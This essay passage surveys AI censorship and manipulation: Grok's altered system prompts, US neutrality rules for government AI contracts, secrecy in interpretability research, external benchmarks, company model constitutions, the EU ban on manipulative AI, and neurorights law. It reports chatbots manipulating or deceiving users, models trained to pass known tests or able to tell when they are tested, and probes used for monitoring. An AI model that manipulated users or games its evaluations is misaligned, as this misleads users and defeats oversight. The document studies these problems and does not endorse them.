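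Ball and Hackemann present this as a case of Musk aligning a model with his own politics. There is good evidence that he wanted to influence Grok's answers in general. He publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with on birth rates, left-wing violence and gender, and the model's tone soon changed. The evidence that he was behind the South African answers is weaker. Somebody clearly meant Grok to discuss the subject, but xAI's statement does not establish that Musk wrote or requested the instruction.

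In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler after xAI had told it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the software around the underlying language model, not the model itself. It said the update had made Grok echo other users' posts, including extremist ones, for 16 hours.

Nobody at xAI has said they wanted these results. A likely explanation is that the model interprets a short instruction based on its training data, where people use "politically incorrect" for everything from mild jokes to Nazi propaganda. A system prompt is so easy to change that an owner may not test how the new wording affects millions of possible conversations.

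The same crudeness helped users notice the instruction, since a chatbot that raises South African politics in a discussion of baseball is obviously following an odd one. A subtler instruction, such as to be slightly more sympathetic to one party only when a user asks about politics, might have gone unnoticed for months.

### Political neutrality in American government contracts

Others besides Musk objected to the politics of American chatbots. Google had suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people after users publicised historically inaccurate and sometimes offensive pictures. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which governs the language models that federal agencies buy.

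The first of the order's two principles requires models to be truthful, prioritize historical accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency bought a model with a hidden instruction like the one about South Africa, the seller would be breaking this rule.

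In December 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to apply the order. Its memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires agencies to write the principles into every new contract for a language model and, where practicable, into existing ones. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report biased answers. Sellers must at least provide their rules for acceptable use, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to send feedback. If a seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The memorandum exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter AL 2026-05* (2026) instructed its contracting officers in May.

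These rules are far narrower than China's. They don't apply to what a company offers the public, and companies don't have to get a chatbot approved before releasing it. A company could sell the government a separate version of its model, though giving everyone the same one might be cheaper.

The order calls for "neutral" AI and names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" among the ideological biases it bars, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reports that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, said the order was mainly aimed at those ideas. Axios also observes that OMB's guidance reads more like the usual terms for a high-risk contract.

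OMB sets no score that a model must reach to count as neutral, so the outcome depends largely on the officials who judge complaints. An administration that regarded one side's views as neutral could push models towards those views by threatening to cancel contracts. But an agency can also use the memorandum to uncover censorship, because it may ask a seller for the model's system prompts, the kinds of answer its filters block, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. Knowing about those changes would help the agency find out whether a model doesn't answer questions about China because of a regulation or because of its training data.

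### Whether users believe what they are told

The audits measured what chatbots wrote but not whether it changed users' beliefs. The persuasion trials give some reason to expect an effect, since short conversations with a chatbot changed people's political opinions. But the participants were paid volunteers, and the chatbots were arguing for a position. A chatbot that refuses to answer makes no argument, and its refusal may alert the user that it is withholding something.

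Pan and Xu expect the effect to depend on who is asking. Someone who knows about Liu Xiaobo learns little from a refusal except that the chatbot censors. A student who has never heard of him might accept that he was a Japanese scientist without looking further. Research on Chinese internet censorship by the political scientist Margaret Roberts suggests that many people would do the same. She found that small obstacles to finding information can deter most users, even when determined ones can get round them.

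A better test would randomly assign people who know little about an event to a censored or an uncensored chatbot, then ask them about it weeks later. It would be hard to run in China, but researchers could recruit Chinese speakers abroad, who can also encounter censored chatbots. In *Controlling information in the age of AI*, testers set their accounts on three Chinese chatbots to New York and asked questions in Simplified Chinese. All three still gave Beijing's official account of China's political system and territory.

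## Proposed safeguards and the objections to them

Most proposed safeguards would restrain a careless laboratory or a dishonest company. But many people most fear a state that uses these methods on its own citizens, and a state can ignore many of the safeguards or write the rules itself. In China, for example, the government decides which chatbots companies may offer, so someone in Beijing who gets the government's official history from one chatbot has much less choice of others to ask than a Chinese speaker in New York.

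### Keeping research private

Researchers could refuse to develop dangerous methods, or develop them and tell only people they trust. In 2023 AI safety researchers debated whether to limit sharing in this way for interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, which includes most methods for reading activations. They worried less about censors than about companies that might use the findings to build more powerful AI before anybody knew how to control it.

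*If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* supports the research but argues against keeping all of it public indefinitely. Its author guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly speed up AI development, and that secrecy would hinder its growth. But if interpretability ever advanced far enough to matter for safety, it would probably produce such insights. Researchers would then need to limit sharing to people who had promised not to use the results to build stronger models.

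A commenter replied that this underestimates the harm of secrecy, because it treats interpretability as a search for one big insight. The commenter compared interpretability to the car, which improved through thousands of small changes as people used it. The commenter thought a world where AI was six months more advanced, but everyone had tools to look inside their models, would be better than a world without those tools.

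Commenters on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* disagreed about how dangerous interpretability tools were. One thought publishing was clearly right because far fewer people worked on interpretability than on making AI more powerful. Another answered that the tools were harmless only because they were weak. If a tool could explain the Go-playing program AlphaGo well enough for a programmer to rewrite it by hand, it would help people improve AI as well as align it. This commenter doubted that anyone could tell in advance which insights would favour alignment.

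Publication rules designed to keep research from helping people build better models might not prevent misuse by censors. A probe that detects a property such as deception looks fairly safe to publish under such rules, because it doesn't show anyone how to build a better model. But probes are also the cheapest way to monitor millions of conversations for signs of disloyalty.

Secrecy also means that only a few organizations have the tools. One participant in the 2023 debate called Anthropic the biggest publisher of interpretability research. If Anthropic stopped publishing, it would keep its tools, but outsiders would lose a way to check its models. A government could also order a company to hand over what it kept secret. Cyberey and Evans gave a similar reason for publishing their work on censorship vectors.

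Refusing to build a tool, as Keller asks people to do with mind-reading, avoids creating a privileged group that has it. But it doesn't stop anyone else from building the tool, and the people who refuse are likely to be the most cautious in the field. A less drastic measure is to publish a finding but withhold whatever would be expensive to reproduce. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, withholds the conversations from its persuasion trials.

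### Asking researchers to think about misuse

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed the statements they wrote. According to Ball and Hackemann's summary, most authors discussed impacts only superficially and emphasised benefits over harms.

The next year, NeurIPS encouraged authors to discuss negative effects but no longer required a statement. *Examining responsibility and deliberation* (Eliassi-Rad, 2022) reports that the conference also introduced a checklist and ethics reviews that could lead to a paper's rejection. ICML, the conference that published Ball and Hackemann's paper, tells authors that a stock sentence is enough when the impacts of their work are well established. Ball and Hackemann think this encourages superficial answers. They cite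 interviews in which computer scientists agreed that they should consider unintended consequences but rarely did, partly because academic culture rewards rapid progress.

Even a thoughtful statement about risks does not restrain anybody. Xenos and colleagues warned that better steering could be misused, and they described their improved method in the same paper.

EU funding rules limited the Human Brain Project, a European research programme costing about €1 billion, to civilian research. Civilian research can still produce tools for police or employers, so in December 2018 Aicardi, Bitsch and colleagues on the project's ethics team proposed a broader standard in *Opinion on 'Responsible Dual Use'*. They defined research of concern as work for political, security, intelligence or military use that could threaten citizens' safety or well-being. They also included work done without responsible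 regard to such uses, so a laboratory could fail the standard through negligence alone.

Aicardi, Akintoye and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical and Social Aspects of Neurorobotics*, add that the EU's definitions of dual use cover goods and technologies, but much brain research is still far from producing either. The ethics team wanted scientists to consider possible uses earlier, while they could still influence those uses.

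Ulnicane, Mahfoud and Salles (2023) report in *Experimentation, learning, and dialogue* that the project then set up a working group, and that researchers from each part of the project wrote short annual self-assessments of possible misuse. Some researchers surveyed their colleagues, who could misunderstand "dual use" as military use and predictably answer that their work had none. Others said that misuse was very unlikely, or that anything can be misused. Ulnicane and colleagues suspect that some were reluctant to speak because they feared for the future of their research.

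Workshops worked better than paperwork. In 2017 and 2018, small groups of mostly junior researchers discussed science-fiction scenarios loosely based on their own work, a format the scientists had suggested. Afterwards, the teams changed how they reported the possible implications of their research. However, the workshops took too much preparation to reach all of the project's more than 100 laboratories, and the people who reported their success had helped run the programme.

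Open science limits what this kind of reflection can achieve, because a laboratory's yearly discussions of its own intentions don't influence what outsiders do with its software. According to Research Professional News, the ethics team warned that openness makes it difficult to manage the applications of brain research responsibly. Researchers at the workshops raised the same problem, since the project was building research tools for outsiders to use.

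### Testing chatbots from outside

Ball and Hackemann want outsiders to check the companies that own the models. They propose public benchmarks, standard sets of questions that measure what a chatbot suppresses and which political views it favours. Existing benchmarks mostly cover one country, a limited set of topics, or the left-right divide. Ball and Hackemann want benchmarks that cover the whole world, also measure authoritarian leanings, and change as politics changes. Companies whose models do well might advertise the results.

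The main advantage of a benchmark is that it doesn't need the model owner's cooperation. Pan and Xu could measure DeepSeek's refusals without asking the company for anything. A benchmark can therefore expose state-ordered censorship, but it cannot stop the censorship.

Small biases are much harder to find than widespread refusals. Suppose a model distorts its answers to a share *s* of all political questions. If an auditor picks *n* questions at random and can recognise a distorted answer, the chance of missing the problem is

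(1 − *s*)ⁿ

If the model distorts 1 in 100 of its answers, an auditor who asks 300 questions has about a 5% chance of missing the problem. If it distorts 1 in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000 questions for the same chance. An auditor who already suspects that a model is lying about a particular election can ask about that election, but distortions are harder to find on topics that nobody thinks to check.

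A company can also train its model to pass a known test. Even then, a pass may not hold for every version of the model, as Perplexity's retrained DeepSeek-R1 showed. Benchmarks are also dual-use, because a censor can use them to find the questions a model still answers too freely. The test questions that China's regulator requires already serve this purpose.

Auditors with access to a model's training data, system prompts and weights could find much more than outsiders who can only ask it questions. For example, they could look for implanted beliefs by comparing the model's activations before and after training, as Slocum and colleagues did. Ball and Hackemann note that the EU already requires companies to disclose information about training methods and data to the authorities, and suggest extending this requirement. But they recognise that such a rule fails if the company is beyond the authorities'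 reach or the state itself is the censor. In China, for example, the government inspects models to make sure they censor.

### Keeping several providers

A test result is of little use to someone with no other chatbot to switch to, so Ball and Hackemann also want many competing providers. They doubt that any single model can be neutral, and compare chatbots to newspapers, which serve readers best when there are several with different views. The Oversight Board's tests partly support this, since some models wrote protest flyers that others refused to write.

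Competition helps less if all the models have learned from the same text. Switching from GPT to Claude, for example, might not remove the influence of Chinese state media. Companies may also apply the strictest country's rules to everyone because it is cheaper than training a separate model for each market. Adding providers increases the number of organisations able to control a popular model. This may be safer than a monopoly, but it gives a would-be manipulator more companies to buy or pressure.

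Users would also need to know to compare answers. Ball and Hackemann recommend teaching people about censorship and manipulation by AI, citing evidence that even short lessons can help people recognise misinformation. This benefit probably would not carry over to conversations with a persuasive chatbot, since participants in the trial with expert persuaders could hardly tell how much of what they read was false.

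Ball and Hackemann respond to the view that alignment research should stop because adults can decide for themselves what to read. Its supporters could argue that a chatbot company has no more duty to check every answer than Microsoft has to check every Word document for extremism. Ball and Hackemann reply that criminals are a danger, and that mistakes will also cause more immediate harm as AI systems act with less supervision. A word processor is also a poor comparison for a chatbot because it cannot supply the contents of a terrorist's manual.

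The opposing view is that the danger is exaggerated because democracies have laws and independent courts. Ball and Hackemann reply that this protection depends on governments being willing and able to enforce the law, including against foreign models. They add that in the United States, constitutional law would probably stop the government from ordering chatbots to censor. The same law might also partly protect a company that chose to manipulate its own chatbot's answers, because the First Amendment restrains the government more than private speakers.

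### What companies promise

Some companies publish rules for their models. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to influence people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning. Businesses that build products on Claude are allowed to restrict what it does, but not to use it against their own users.

Anthropic also asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Its argument starts from the same fact as the alignment trap, that taking power has always required the cooperation of many people. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help, as a soldier might. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether those gaining power use a fair process, remain accountable and act openly.

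OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values, including honesty and human agency, but makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation. Faithfulness alone would not stop a user intent on manipulating other people, so protection against manipulation depends on the other values and on the boundaries OpenAI sets.

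Outsiders can compare these promises with what the models do. Claude Opus 4.6 came out after the constitution, yet it argued effectively for false conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues told it to. This shows that a written rule against manipulation is not enough to prevent persuasive falsehoods, though it doesn't show that Claude manipulates people without such instructions.

It is much harder to verify how a model would behave during an attempted coup. A tester can simulate one, but the model may identify it as a test. The constitution also covers only the Claude models that Anthropic offers for general use, so a government customer could have a specialised model with different rules.

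Even a sincere refusal might not last. Anthropic wants Claude to be able to refuse orders but not to resist retraining, because a model with flawed values might otherwise prevent anyone from correcting them. This precaution is reasonable, but it means whoever took over the company could train the refusal away. A state that builds its own models can write different rules. In China, for example, companies train chatbots to follow "core socialist values," which are also a set of written principles.

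### The European ban on manipulative AI

Laws can impose penalties on a company that breaks its promises. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulative systems outright. A system falls under the ban only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Its aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
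3. It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate clause bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A chatbot secretly instructed to sell a mental health app, as in the experiment by Shen and colleagues, might well deceive a user into buying a subscription they would not otherwise have wanted. But the law might not apply if the only harm was the price of the subscription. If the chatbot persuaded a suicidal user to stop seeing a doctor, the harm would clearly be significant.

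Political persuasion is harder to fit into the definition. A chatbot that overwhelms someone with mostly accurate facts may not be using a deceptive technique. Even if it were, a regulator would have to show that it had impaired people's decisions and that significant harm was likely. A randomised trial could measure how far it moved opinions on average, but the harm done by a changed vote is much harder to establish. A chatbot that declines to discuss a massacre would probably escape the ban.

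The Act applies to public authorities as well as companies, but it exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It bans AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, so a company generally could not use such AI to measure how employees felt about their chief executive. However, an army that used it to test generals' loyalty to their president could claim the military exemption.

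### Laws on brain data

The main laws and recommendations on brain data differ in whom they bind:

| Measure | Who has to comply | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitutional amendment (2021) | the state and private companies | depends on Chilean courts |
| Neural data laws in US states, including Colorado, California and Montana | mainly companies | not aimed at police or intelligence agencies |
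| UNESCO's Recommendation (2025) | nobody, though member states adopted it | no penalties |
| UN Secretary-General's recommendations (2026) | nobody | no penalties or timetable |

Chile's amendment requires the law to especially protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. The first major case involved Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment. He bought an EEG headset from the American company Emotiv, which stored his recordings on its servers. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told Chilean authorities to examine the device. In *Brain Privacy Rights Are Not Enough*, Muñoz (2024), who had prepared a brief for the case, calls this the world's first ruling to protect brain data collected by a consumer device.

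The ruling shows that a court can enforce such a right against a foreign company, but not what would happen if Chile's own security services were collecting the data.

Elsewhere, makers of consumer devices such as headbands and ear pods can sell or share the brain data they collect without restriction, according to UN News (2025). Moens, in *UN warns against technology used to read citizens’ minds*, cites a 2024 review of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies by the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for laws to protect brain data. Most of the companies' privacy policies set no limits on how the companies used brain data, and more than half explicitly allowed sharing it.

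Some American state laws treat neural data as sensitive information, but they leave gaps. Colorado's law covers neural data only when someone uses it, or intends to use it, to identify a person, so it might not cover a company that infers a customer's mood without trying to identify anyone.

*Harmful uses of patentable neurotechnology* proposes that patent examiners flag risky devices to the relevant agencies while still granting the patents. Regulators would learn of a device before it reached the market, because companies usually apply for patents early and have to describe their inventions in detail. European patent examiners already check whether an invention would offend public policy or morality, though they reject one on those grounds only in extreme cases. If examiners flagged the delivery drivers' headset, labour and consumer regulators could require a design that detected drowsiness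 but could not punish drivers for taking breaks. The proposal could work well for commercial products, but it would miss equipment made by a secret police force, which has no need to patent it.

### Whether minds need new rights

Muñoz argues that privacy laws are too weak because privacy can give way to other interests. Recording a bus driver's brain activity to detect fatigue might be justified, for example, but no public interest would justify searching the recording for the driver's politics or religion. Muñoz therefore wants an absolute right to freedom of thought. Muñoz reads existing human rights documents as protecting outward expressions of thought, such as speech and worship, more than thought itself.

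The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz considers new neurorights misguided because freedom of thought and mental integrity are already rights. He makes this case in *We don't need new neurorights, we should develop the ones we have*, an interview published by the Catalan university UOC. Treating the existing rights as missing could weaken them, and new rights might offer less protection. He would rather have courts and UN bodies explain how the existing rights apply to brain technology.

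Muñoz and Bublitz want similar protections and disagree mostly about whether the existing texts are clear enough. Bublitz would ban any intervention that reveals or alters thoughts without consent, except in extraordinary cases, even if the ban made policing harder. He would also regulate consumer devices strictly and perhaps suspend non-medical brain implants, while avoiding rules that would hold back treatments.

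The court cases give each of them some support. India's Supreme Court relied on existing rights when it ruled against forced brain tests, which favours Bublitz. Chile's court relied on both the new protection for brain activity and the older right to privacy. Bublitz admits that what freedom of thought covers is still unsettled and that cases may take years to reach the courts. A new right could speed this up if it were more specific.

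The difference hardly matters to someone living under a dictatorship, because either kind of right needs a judge who can rule against the government and officials who will obey the ruling. China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects freedom of thought, in 1998 but has never ratified it.

### What the UN has asked governments to do

In November 2025, the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. Infomediu's *Ethics of neurotechnology* (2025) describes it as the first global framework of its kind. According to CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology*, the Recommendation calls for explicit consent and a ban on non-therapeutic uses on children, and warns against intrusive monitoring in schools and workplaces.

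Muñoz describes one such case, a Chinese government pilot that used EEG devices to track how well primary school pupils paid attention. China belongs to UNESCO, but the Recommendation does not oblige it to end such projects. The Recommendation may still help parents or local officials who want to object, because they can cite a standard that UNESCO's members have adopted.

Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026) summarises António Guterres's main recommendations on the use of brain technology by police, courts and prisons. He wants states to ban compulsory lie detection by brain scan, along with forced prediction of behaviour, decoding of thoughts or memories, and brain stimulation. He also says that courts should not admit neural data obtained through torture or in violation of freedom of thought, and that independent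 scientists should check the validity of any method before a court relies on it.

Guterres also recognises that people in custody may not feel free to refuse a test. Anyone who agrees to one should have an independent lawyer and be able to withdraw consent, and courts should examine that consent by the strictest standards. These rules would be stricter than India's rules on voluntary BEOS tests.

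The recommendations also cover consumer devices. Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026) reports a warning that governments could obtain recordings from gaming or wellness headsets and use them in court. A ban on forced scans would not prevent this if the person had worn the headset voluntarily. Guterres therefore asks states to limit how anyone collects, keeps, sells or reuses neural data.

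His recommendations come closest to addressing the fear about dictators, since he asks states to ban neurotechnology for social control. But the governments that would have to pass and enforce this ban include those most likely to want the technology for that purpose. They could also call a loyalty test a matter of national security instead of criminal justice, or a voluntary condition of employment.

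Police may also find uses for neurotechnology that they consider legitimate. INTERPOL and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime are jointly exploring opportunities for its "responsible use" in law enforcement, as well as its risks, and have asked the public for examples of both.
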